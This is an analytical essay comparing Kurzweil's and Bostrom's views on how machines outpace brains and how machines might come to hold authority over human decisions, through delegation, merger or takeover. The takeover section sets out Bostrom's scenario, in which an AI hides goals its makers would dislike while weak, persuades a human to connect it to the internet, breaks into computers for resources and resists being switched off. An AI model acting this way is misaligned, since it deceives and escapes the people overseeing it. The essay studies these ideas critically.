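# Kurzweil and Bostrom on machine speed, data processing and control over human decisions

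## What do Kurzweil and Bostrom say machines do better than brains?

Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom are among the best-known writers on what may follow once machines think better than people do. Kurzweil is an American inventor who worked on text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesisers before becoming a principal researcher at Google. Bostrom is a philosopher who spent much of his career at the University of Oxford. Both begin by comparing the brain and the computer as physical equipment, and on most counts they find the computer ahead or likely to get ahead. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, while Bostrom warns that one system could gain control over everyone.

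Kurzweil's main list of machine advantages is in the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available as the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005). He returned to the subject in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Bostrom covered it in three pages in *Superintelligence* (2009), his answer to the annual question that the website Edge put to scientists and writers. He covered it at length in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*.

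The "Singularity" in Kurzweil's titles is a future period in which technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. He expects it around 2045. He bases that date on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In the 2024 book he estimates that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is roughly thirteen and a half doublings, or one every sixteen months. Kurzweil treats biological intelligence, by contrast, as effectively fixed. In 2009 Bostrom listed better infant nutrition, education, drugs and genetic selection as ways to raise human brain power, and thought all of them worth pursuing. But he too thought that biological brains might in the longer run stop being the main seat of intelligence on Earth.

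### Good and Vinge

This reasoning goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. (Kurzweil, like most writers, dates the paper to 1965.) Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

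He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993) included the condition when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Kurzweil opened a section with the same passage in 2005 but ended his quotation just before the condition.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He added a point about simulation to Good's argument. Evolution tests solutions on living animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection can work. People can use a model of the world in their heads to ask "what if" and discard a bad idea without living through it. Vinge thought that this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A machine that ran these simulations at much higher speed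 would be a further step of the same kind. Vinge expected the result to differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil also quotes this passage, directly above Good's.

### Serial work, parallel work and emulated brains

Kurzweil and Bostrom both rely on computer engineering's distinction between serial and parallel work. In serial work, such as long division, each step needs the result of the step before. In parallel work, the steps do not depend on one another, as when a hundred clerks each sort a sack of post. Adding clerks speeds up the sorting, but only a quicker clerk speeds up the long division.

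Most real jobs mix the two. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the rule for the mixture in 1967, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses it in a survey of the same ground that Kurzweil and Bostrom cover. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, then n processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

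If nine-tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it about 9.9 times faster than one would, and a million still fall just short of ten times. A single processor that works ten times faster speeds up the whole job tenfold, because it also speeds up the part that can't run in parallel. Sotala adds a qualification from the computer scientist John Gustafson that, in practice, people often use extra processors to take on a larger problem instead of the same one. Extra parallel power might therefore let a mind follow more trains of thought at once, or weigh more considerations in a single decision, even if it thought no faster.

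Kurzweil attributes the human gift for recognising patterns to the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections between neurons, all operating at the same time. Bostrom points out that each neuron is slow. It fires at most about 200 times a second, so in under a second a brain can complete little more than a hundred steps in a row, and perhaps only a few dozen. Yet many of the most useful procedures in computer science are long chains of steps that do not split up easily. Irving John Good had already guessed, in a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, that computers would reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel".

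The examples below depend on the idea of a whole brain emulation, or "upload", a proposed computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. In the method Bostrom described in 2009, technicians would scan a brain in thin slices, and software would assemble the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. A large enough computer would then run the map, using models of how the basic elements behave. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The idea is popular in arguments about speed because it makes them easy to state. If the same emulation ran on hardware twice as fast, it would be the same person thinking twice as fast.

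Emulation would also take a great deal of computing. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that running one brain in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second. They expected a million dollars to buy that much computing sometime between about 2019 and 2044. An AI designed from scratch might need far less, because it wouldn't have to copy how the brain works. The lowest guess Sotala collects for such a system is 10¹¹ FLOP per second.

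### The two lists side by side

Kurzweil's long bulleted list mixes the advantages of machines with forecasts about nanotechnology and virtual reality. Bostrom's tidier list gives five advantages of hardware and five of software. AI Impacts reprints it from his 2014 book, with permission, in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

Bostrom lists speed first, and both he and Kurzweil give figures for it. These figures are for component speed, meaning how fast a single part works, such as a neuron firing or a transistor switching. One hertz is one cycle per second.

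| Comparison | Brain | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil 2005, travel of signals | about 100 metres per second | about 300 million metres per second | 3 million times |
| Kurzweil 2005, switching of circuits | no figure | no figure | more than 1 million times |
| Bostrom 2009, one neuron against an artificial one | no figure | no figure | 1 million times |
| Bostrom 2014, firing or switching rate | about 200 hertz | about 2 billion hertz | 10 million times |
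| Bostrom 2014, travel of signals | 120 metres per second or less | 300 million metres per second | 2.5 million times |
| Kurzweil 2024, processing cycles | several hundred per second | several billion per second | about 10 million times |

The two men agree closely, with small differences that come from rounding and from which part each chose. Kurzweil also expected the gap to widen. In 2005 he expected three-dimensional carbon nanotube circuits to run at trillions of cycles per second, compared with a few billion for the chips of that time.

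Bostrom, unlike Kurzweil, argues that faster signals allow a larger mind. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a question and an answer within ten milliseconds, a signal has five milliseconds each way. At 120 metres per second, a brain's signals cover 60 centimetres in that time, so the brain has to fit inside a sphere about 60 centimetres across, with a volume of roughly 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system under the same rule could fill about 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. The skull also limits a person to somewhat under 100 billion neurons, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse and draw on more machines by cable. Bostrom conceded in 2014 that the brain as a whole still compared well with digital computers in processing power, although the largest supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for it.

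Kurzweil counts memory as a traditional strength of machines, which can store billions of facts exactly and recall them instantly. He adds that through the internet they will have access to everything that people and machines know. Bostrom says human working memory, which keeps things in mind during a task, holds about four or five chunks of information, such as familiar words or known patterns on a chessboard. He warns that comparing this directly with a computer's working memory would be misleading. He claims only that a digital mind could have a larger working memory, and that it might then grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work through piece by piece. For long-term memory, he cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits (about 125 megabytes), a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone of 2014.

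Bostrom and Kurzweil both argue that machines can copy what they have learned, an advantage that does not depend on hardware figures. Bostrom points out that a new brain starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned, while software can be copied exactly, in any number, until the available computers are full. In 2009 he described each copy as starting life "fully-fledged". Sotala writes that a child needs two to three decades before it can do productive work, and that raising one in the United States for eighteen years costs between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars, in figures from 2010. A digital copy costs only the hardware it runs on. Kurzweil writes that once a machine has mastered a skill, it can perform it repeatedly at high speed without tiring, and other machines can download it.

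Kurzweil introduces machines' ability to share knowledge, for example by downloading it, with the words "perhaps most important". People share what they know through language, which is much slower than a data link. Kurzweil also imagines a million machines pooling their resources and memories to become one machine, then separating again. Bostrom gives a more specific example, in which a billion copies of one program could synchronize their databases at intervals, so that every copy knew whatever any copy had learned in the past hour. He limits the claim to minds that store knowledge in a common format. He expects that the first brain emulations would lack one, because each would keep its knowledge in the particular wiring of the brain it came from.

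The lists match least well on simulation. Kurzweil puts mental "what-if" experiments among the traditional strengths of *human* intelligence, along with pattern recognition and the ability to learn from experience. He claims that machines will acquire these strengths, which he expected by the end of the 2020s, and then combine them with their own speed, memory and sharing. The idea that faster what-ifs change everything comes from the Vinge quotation in his chapter. Bostrom's list has no entry for simulating the world. The closest entry is editability, the ease of trying out changes in software. A researcher could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain's cortex, or make them more excitable, and see what happened, which would be far more difficult in a living brain. Sotala describes how a mind might use this on itself by making thousands of copies with a different modification in each,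 testing them over a long period, and deleting the ones that turned out worse or no better.

Some other items on Bostrom's list have only a loose counterpart on Kurzweil's, or none. Bostrom says that transistors are more reliable than neurons, and that processors do not get tired after a few hours or decay after a few decades. Kurzweil makes much the same point about consistent performance. Bostrom's "goal coordination" has no real equivalent in Kurzweil's chapter. Large groups of people waste effort because their members want different things, and a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with one shared goal, would avoid that. Bostrom's last software advantage is specialised faculties. The brain has dedicated machinery for vision but none for textbook geometry, so people find seeing easy and geometry hard, even though seeing takes a massive amount of computation. A digital mind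 could have equally dedicated machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy. Kurzweil makes a partly similar point when he writes that machines will have complete freedom of design and access to their own source code. He also applies the idea to people. In the 2024 book he expects them to connect the upper layers of their neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does most abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and so to think in ways they cannot now imagine.

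### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom calls a mind with such advantages a "superintelligence", which he defined in 2009 as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. In his 2014 book, he divides superintelligence into three forms.

In *Speed superintelligence*, Pablo defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what an ordinary human mind can, but much faster. The clearest example is an emulated brain running on fast hardware.

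A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects, each of which may be quite ordinary. Leo and Pablo write in *Collective superintelligence* that the performance of the whole must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The advantages of copying, shared memory and shared goals all apply to this form.

*Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, such as apes, which could not do algebra even if they had more time.

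*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a group that read Bostrom's book in 2014, uses an internet search for a fact to illustrate how speed differs from numbers. One person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only somewhat sooner than one would alone. The guide also notes that companies and governments, today's nearest things to collective intelligences, tend to move slowly compared with the people in them. Bostrom accepts that the three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, and calls this a difference in "direct reach". He also argues that any one of them could in time create the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

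### What a million-fold speedup would mean

The figures in the table describe individual parts, but the best-known examples in Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books concern thinking speed, which is how fast a whole system reasons. Kurzweil connects the two in an imaginary conversation at the end of his first chapter. He says that a machine structured like a human brain would think at least a million times faster than a person, even on the circuits of 2004. The ratio carries over from the parts to the whole because the structures are similar. How closely real systems match it has to be measured.

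Bostrom begins more modestly, with an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed. In a passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, he says such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a book that takes a person ten hours would take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would feel like 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break.

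Bostrom then imagines that a friend of this fast mind drops a teacup. The mind watches the cup sink towards the carpet "over the course of several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. An object dropped from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds to land, where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 metres per second squared. A drop of one metre therefore takes 0.45 seconds, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience as about 4,500 seconds, or 75 minutes. For the fall to last three hours, the mind would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed, or the cup would have to fall from nearly six metres. Bostrom's figure is therefore too high by a factor of two or three, but the outside world would still be very slow to such a mind. In *Superintelligence 5*, he suggests that it might cope by being very small or by living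 in a virtual world.

Bostrom writes that an emulation running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours multiplied by a million is eight million hours, or about 913 years of nonstop work. Kurzweil similarly writes that for scientists who have become a million times more intelligent and work a million times faster, "an hour would result in a century of progress". A million hours is about 114 years. Both estimates are roughly correct for nonstop work, but they are low by the standard of human scholars, who sleep and take weekends. At 2,000 working hours a year, Bostrom's day contains 4,000 years of work and Kurzweil's hour contains 500.

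Kurzweil's century of progress comes from the speed alone, not from the million-fold gain in intelligence. Bostrom's millennium of intellectual work measures thinking, whereas Kurzweil's progress depends on what might be called completion speed, the time it takes to finish a piece of work, including waiting, checking and correction.

Sotala points out that even a mind 10 percent faster than a rival would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. He thinks that would be enough to outcompete a rival with equal skills and resources.

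Both traditions also consider advantages other than speed. In 1993 Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that it was the most important kind. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a faster human mind, and he thought the difference profound, although he could not say precisely what it would be like. Bostrom made a similar point in his answer for Edge. He said that faster processing was machines' most obvious advantage, but that they might also have better architectures and better ways of learning. He called these advantages "qualitative", thought them harder to predict, and said they might matter even more than processing power and memory.

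## How do they argue from faster machines to machine decisions?

A machine can be better than people at a task without having any say in what happens. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays faster and more accurately than its doctors. The program has more capability than the doctors at this task. If the hospital also lets it discharge patients without asking anyone, the hospital has given it decision authority, which is the power to decide what happens rather than advise on the decision or carry it out. If the program changed discharge orders against the hospital's instructions, it would have taken that authority.

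Kurzweil and Bostrom collect figures on speed, memory and copying, but these concern only what machines can do. Showing that machines would gain authority over human decisions takes a further argument, and their books contain three. People may delegate their decisions to machines, they may merge with machines, or a machine may take control from them. Kurzweil relies mostly on merger and Bostrom on takeover. The delegation argument is older than their books.

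### Delegation

By 2005, Kurzweil saw people already delegating tasks to computers. In a chapter available from the Kurzweil Library, he lists reading electrocardiograms and medical images, flying and landing aircraft, making credit and financial decisions, and controlling the tactical decisions of automated weapons. He offers the list as evidence of capability, but the tasks differ in how much authority they give the computer. A computer's reading of an electrocardiogram usually goes to a doctor, whereas an automated loan refusal is final unless somebody reviews it. The philosopher Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives later examples of outputs that decide the outcome, such as denying bail, sending a donor organ to another patient and engaging a military target.

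Kurzweil had already reprinted an argument about where this might lead in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician and "Unabomber" whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it in a preprint that Kurzweil gave him in a hotel bar. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for *Wired*, reprinted the passage again. He thought Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

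1. Computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people can.
2. Machine decisions bring better results than human ones, so people let machines make more and more of them.
3. Society and its problems grow so complex that people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently.
4. People come to depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
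5. The machines are then in effective control, although nobody chose to hand it over and no machine seized it.

The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't assume that anyone acts foolishly. Letting the machine decide is the better choice for each person each time, and the harm appears only when the choices are added up. Kaczynski's passage doesn't mention speed, but speed would support premises 2 and 3, because a faster machine can consider more before a deadline and people find it harder to follow a system that runs at machine speed. Premise 1 is stronger than the conclusion requires, since a country could come to depend on a program that ran its electricity grid even if the program could do nothing else.

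Premise 2 does not distinguish taking a machine's advice from letting it decide. A bank can use a program's credit score and still leave the loan decision to an officer, and only observation can show how often the officer would overrule the score. Premise 4 treats "the machines" as a single system that can only be left on or turned off. A country that could not manage without its grid software could still replace one program with another, or give it different instructions, and so keep its authority over what the software is for. It would lose that option only if people could no longer tell a good replacement from a bad one, so the argument depends most on premise 3.

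Müller describes one way premise 3 could come true. People affected by an automated decision often can't find out how the system reached it. If the system learned patterns from data, even experts may not know what those patterns are. He cites Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, who thought that relying on a supposedly superior system that can't explain its decisions was a fundamental problem for democracy. Müller also cites the reply that expecting machines to explain their decisions may be a double standard, because people often explain their own badly. In *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, Kahn (2024) says the danger is less that machines will outwit people than that people will surrender too much decision-making to them. He considers this danger as relevant now as in the 1960s.

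Kaczynski also expected most people to lose their authority even if humans kept control of the machines, because a tiny elite would hold that control. The elite would no longer need anyone else's work, and might kill the rest of humanity or persuade it to stop having children. A kinder elite would look after everyone's needs and supply wholesome hobbies, but would reduce people to "the status of domestic animals".

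Joy also drew support from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people couldn't afford to live. He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output. Such competition would also push firms to delegate decisions to machines, since a firm that waited for human approval could lose business to one that didn't.

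Joy's answer was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States giving up biological weapons unconditionally, followed by the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Relinquishment is meant to stop the process before Kaczynski's premise 1 comes true, not to refute premises 2 to 4.

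But Joy worried mainly about self-replication, because one robot or engineered organism might become many, while a bomb explodes only once. A government can write a rule against machines that copy themselves, but it would struggle to say when a useful credit program had become too dangerous to allow. Joy himself admitted that the new technologies do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, and that checking compliance would take inspection on an unprecedented scale.

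### Wiener and Samuel on slow human reactions

Forty years before Joy, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, explained why keeping the right to step in might do little to protect people who delegate a decision to a machine. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) wrote that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But the machine may finish its task long before they do, and their criticism then comes too late to change anything. A driver, for example, may hit a wall before he can see the danger and stop the car.

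People can control a machine only if they can notice what is happening, understand it and intervene before the machine's action becomes irreversible. A machine can act too fast for this even if it is no more intelligent than its operator.

An off switch does not solve the problem Wiener described, because an operator who gets information too late doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because his brain gets no information about their position. He gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped the factory six months earlier. Here *t*ₘ is measured in months, so the difficulty is not limited to very fast machines. Wiener said that it arises whenever two controllers work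 together on very different time scales.

Wiener also drew on a checkers program that could beat the person who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of working and training. He concluded that such machines had escaped the completely effective control of their makers. He expected learning machines to be used in a "push-button war". They would have to train on war games, because real nuclear wars would leave too few people to learn from them. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He advised anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt to be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

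Wiener's account of slavery comes closer to Kaczynski's argument. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could have both completely. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves had dominated less intelligent Roman owners, even though the owners had all the legal authority.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a well-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes an extract in which he says that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts reassure the public in a similar way.

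Samuel had some grounds for mentioning genies, since Wiener had used stories about genies and magic wishes. But the bottle factory has no will either. It does what its owner told it to do, and his own instruction and late news together ruin him. Samuel also concedes a good deal by mentioning "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who writes down a final goal may never look at the smaller goals that a machine derives from it. Wiener had made the same complaint when he wrote that automatic programming leaves the designer without an effective understanding of many of the machine's steps.

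Samuel and Wiener disagreed more about blame than about how machines work. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, complained that people who shared Wiener's view were "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then he considered computers a million times faster than the brain, the same figure that Kurzweil and Bostrom would use. He thought that recent progress would have made Wiener even more worried, but he still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He was also untroubled by delegating work to machines. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines", although they still seemed to need human intelligence.

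### Merger

On Kurzweil's account nobody hands over decisions to a rival, because people and machines become one civilization. His argument in the Kurzweil Library's chapter comes to this:

1. The capacity of biological intelligence is effectively fixed.
2. Machine intelligence has begun to enter the brain, through neural implants, and will at least double in power each year.
3. The nonbiological part of human intelligence will therefore "ultimately predominate".
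4. Even that part will derive from biological design and will continue human civilization.
5. The machines will therefore be human, and so will their decisions.

Kurzweil states the first four steps and the first half of the fifth. He leaves the remark about decisions for the reader to infer.

Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 by arithmetic. Suppose the machine part starts with one-millionth of the power of the biological part. If it doubles every year, it equals the biological part after about 20 years. After 30 years it is about a thousand times as powerful, and the biological part supplies about 0.1 percent of the total. Kurzweil expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century, which is about eighty doublings after the two are equal.

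However, the part of a system that does most of the processing doesn't necessarily make the decisions. A company's computers do almost all of its arithmetic, but its directors decide what to buy. Step 5 follows only if the person's wishes still direct the much larger machine part, or if the machine part has by then become the person. Kurzweil relies on the point that the machines will come from us, but that doesn't ensure that they will do what we want, just as children don't always do what their parents want.

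Kurzweil's characters raise the problem in the imaginary conversation that closes the chapter. George, a machine intelligence of 2048, offers to rewrite the résumé of Molly, an ordinary woman of 2004. She says she can do that perfectly well herself, and she suspects that the machines will keep her happy and in the dark. George replies that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would first have to be "enhanced". Charles Darwin, another guest, remarks that machines will design their own successors. Ned Ludd, who is named after the legendary leader of the English machine-breakers, points out that humans would then be out of the loop.

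George promises that the machines will feel reverence for their biological heritage. Molly says this would make her a revered pet. Ned agrees, and cites Kaczynski for the view that people will become contented pets but will not be free. This changes Kaczynski's argument slightly, because in the passage that Joy reprints, people still control the machines, and well-meaning members of a human elite keep other people like domestic animals.

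Ray answers that preserving biological people would take very few resources, since all life on Earth uses less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He compares it to preserving the rain forest, which does not reassure Molly. George adds that preservation "has been the consensus for at least several years now", but Molly had no part in that consensus, and her safety depends on the goodwill of minds that could have decided otherwise.

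Kurzweil also writes outside the dialogue that superhuman intelligences will *appear* to be devoted servants to people who stay unenhanced, and that granting these people's wishes will occupy only a trivial part of the available intelligence. Merger therefore gives unenhanced people excellent service but no authority to insist on it. In the dialogue, Molly also foresees "a lot of pressure to go over to the other side", so even the choice to merge might not be entirely free.

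Joy doubted that people who merge with machines would still be the same people. He thought a robotic existence would be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that humanity might well be lost on the way. His friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of a supercomputer company, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Gradual change would at least give people chances to stop, but they can also get used to losing authority, as Kaczynski expected them to.

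### Takeover

In Bostrom's 2014 book, a machine can gain authority that nobody meant to give it. His argument has more steps than the other two:

1. One AI system becomes superintelligent while its rivals are still well behind.
2. It has, or can acquire, the skills that win power.
3. It uses them to gain money, computing power, human helpers and new technology.
4. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
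5. It has a goal that control of the world would serve, so it uses the advantage.
6. A single agency then has the final say over what happens in the world.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom calls the result of step 6 a "singleton", meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a machine or a tyrant, but it could also be a democratic world government. A decisive strategic advantage could belong to an AI or to the people who control an obedient one, who would then be in much the same position as Kaczynski's elite.

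The skills in step 2 are strategic, social and technical. Strategic skill lets a system plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. Social skill lets it recruit people, and if its makers had shut it off from the internet, it might talk one of them into connecting it. Technical skill lets it break into computers, which could yield money and processing power, and invent things such as weapons and surveillance systems. Bostrom adds the ability to earn money and to improve intelligence. A system good enough at improving itself could use that skill to acquire the others.

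Bostrom argues that such a system has reason to cooperate while it is weak and to hide any goal its makers would dislike. It would act openly only when they could no longer stop it. Its makers might therefore give it a good deal of authority before it took any, which would leave it less to seize.

Speed matters most in steps 1 and 3, because it affects how far one system can get ahead and how quickly it can use its lead. It does not establish step 5, because a very fast system with no use for power would leave the world alone. Bostrom fills this gap with two claims about goals. The first is that intelligence does not determine a system's goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial or harmful one. The second, called "instrumental convergence", is that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, because almost any goal is easier to reach with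 more resources and without being switched off.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, credits early work on instrumental convergence to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro. He defends it against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had written that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" turn out to be wrong, and how hard it is to predict AI behaviour from first principles. Haggstrom replies that nobody denied the complications, and that if Amodei's experience shows the prediction will fail in a way that is good for humanity, he should explain how. Amodei's point weakens any claim that takeover is certain, but it gives no reason to expect a superintelligent system to be safe, because behaviour that is hard to predict could turn out either way.

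From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, which possibly gave it a decisive advantage, but it did not try to rule the world. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan for international control, which, as Joy recounts, the United Nations never adopted, and three years later the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. Bostrom discusses this case in his book and argues that governments hold back partly because they fear the consequences, because their own members disagree and because they can be content with less than everything. An AI might have none of these reasons. If he is right, we can learn little about machines from the American example, but it does show that step 5 needs its own argument even when step 4 is true.

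### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In all three arguments, machines become "more intelligent" than people. Müller objects that Kurzweil and Bostrom treat intelligence as one measurable quantity, like height, on which any two minds could be compared. Intelligence may not work this way. To say whether a chess champion who negotiates badly is more intelligent than a good negotiator who is hopeless at chess, somebody has to decide how much each skill counts.

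The best reply is that a machine can be ahead of people even without a common scale for comparing different skills. If it scores higher than a person on every skill, it comes out ahead however much weight each skill is given. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence fits this case because it requires a lead in *every* significant domain. If the machine is ahead in nine skills and behind in the tenth, the ranking depends on the weights, and "more intelligent" no longer has one clear meaning.

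Some of the arguments hold even if the machine isn't better than people at everything. People will delegate a task to a machine that does it better. Wiener's machine only has to be too fast for people to interrupt. A system that tries to take over only needs enough of the skills that win power to defeat the people and machines opposing it.

Müller's objection weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Bostrom's. Kurzweil claims that the nonbiological part of our intelligence will predominate and will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful. Both claims need a unit that applies to brains and machines alike. Computing power is such a unit, but Kurzweil himself calls brain size and computer capacity enabling factors and writes that neither is the sole determinant of intelligence. The objection also affects the first step of Bostrom's takeover argument. For one system to outpace its rivals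 by improving itself, getting better at designing AI has to make it better at other things too, and that does not follow from the definition of superintelligence.

### Kurzweil in 2024 and Bostrom in 2026

Kurzweil has kept to merger. In 2024 he still described AI as an extension of ourselves and not as a competitor.

Bostrom's emphasis has changed more. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about people alive now. Some critics compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and about 170,000 people die every day.

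His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, it keeps everyone's risk of death at about the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33 percent.

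Bostrom then considers delay, which gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is between zero and a few years. It is much longer when the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. For many settings of the model, he recommends moving quickly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with abilities as broad as a person's) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

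Bostrom has not withdrawn the takeover argument. The paper still lists "catastrophic misalignment", in which a powerful system pursues goals harmful to people, among the possible outcomes. But he has changed whose interests he counts. In a 2003 paper, he counted all possible future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He leaves a new analysis of that kind for later work.

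The simple model also largely leaves out decision authority. In it, superintelligence either kills everyone or gives them very long lives, so it would count as a success if everyone lived for centuries while a machine made all the important decisions. Bostrom's more general formula could account for this loss of control by giving that life a lower quality. But even if people thought it only half as good as life today, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. When he describes the benefits, Bostrom writes that superintelligence could "advise us" on world-scale decisions, which would leave those decisions with people. He also writes that it could "steer or stabilize" developments that might otherwise go wrong, which may take some decisions away from them.

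Haggstrom counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most, but the paper alarmed him. He points out that for some settings it recommends launching immediately despite a 95 percent risk of disaster. He finds it strange that a philosopher known for his concern with the far future should count only the living, and he doesn't think stating that limit openly excuses it. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for choosing what to study first, though Bostrom might answer that a model has to start somewhere, and warns that disaster could come before the rest of the analysis is done.

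Haggstrom also argues that the paper measures people's well-being and neglects what they want. Many people care about future generations, and he expects that most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Above all, he objects that the paper does not mention consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone else. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

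## How much faster than people are today's machines?

The ten-million-fold lead that Kurzweil and Bostrom report compares a computer chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate. Whether a machine will settle a matter before people can depends on how fast it reasons and how soon it finishes, and its lead is much smaller on both measures.

| What is timed | Machine's lead over people | Basis of the figure |
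|---|---|---|
| Component speed | about 10 million times | a chip at 2 billion hertz against a neuron at 200 hertz |
| Thinking speed | about 3 to 300 times | language models writing 11 to 1,000 tokens per second, against a person speaking |
| Completion speed | about 33 times | up to 64 AI agents rewriting a large program in 11 days, against an estimated year for three engineers |

These figures come from different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how the lead shrinks.

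### From fast parts to a fast mind

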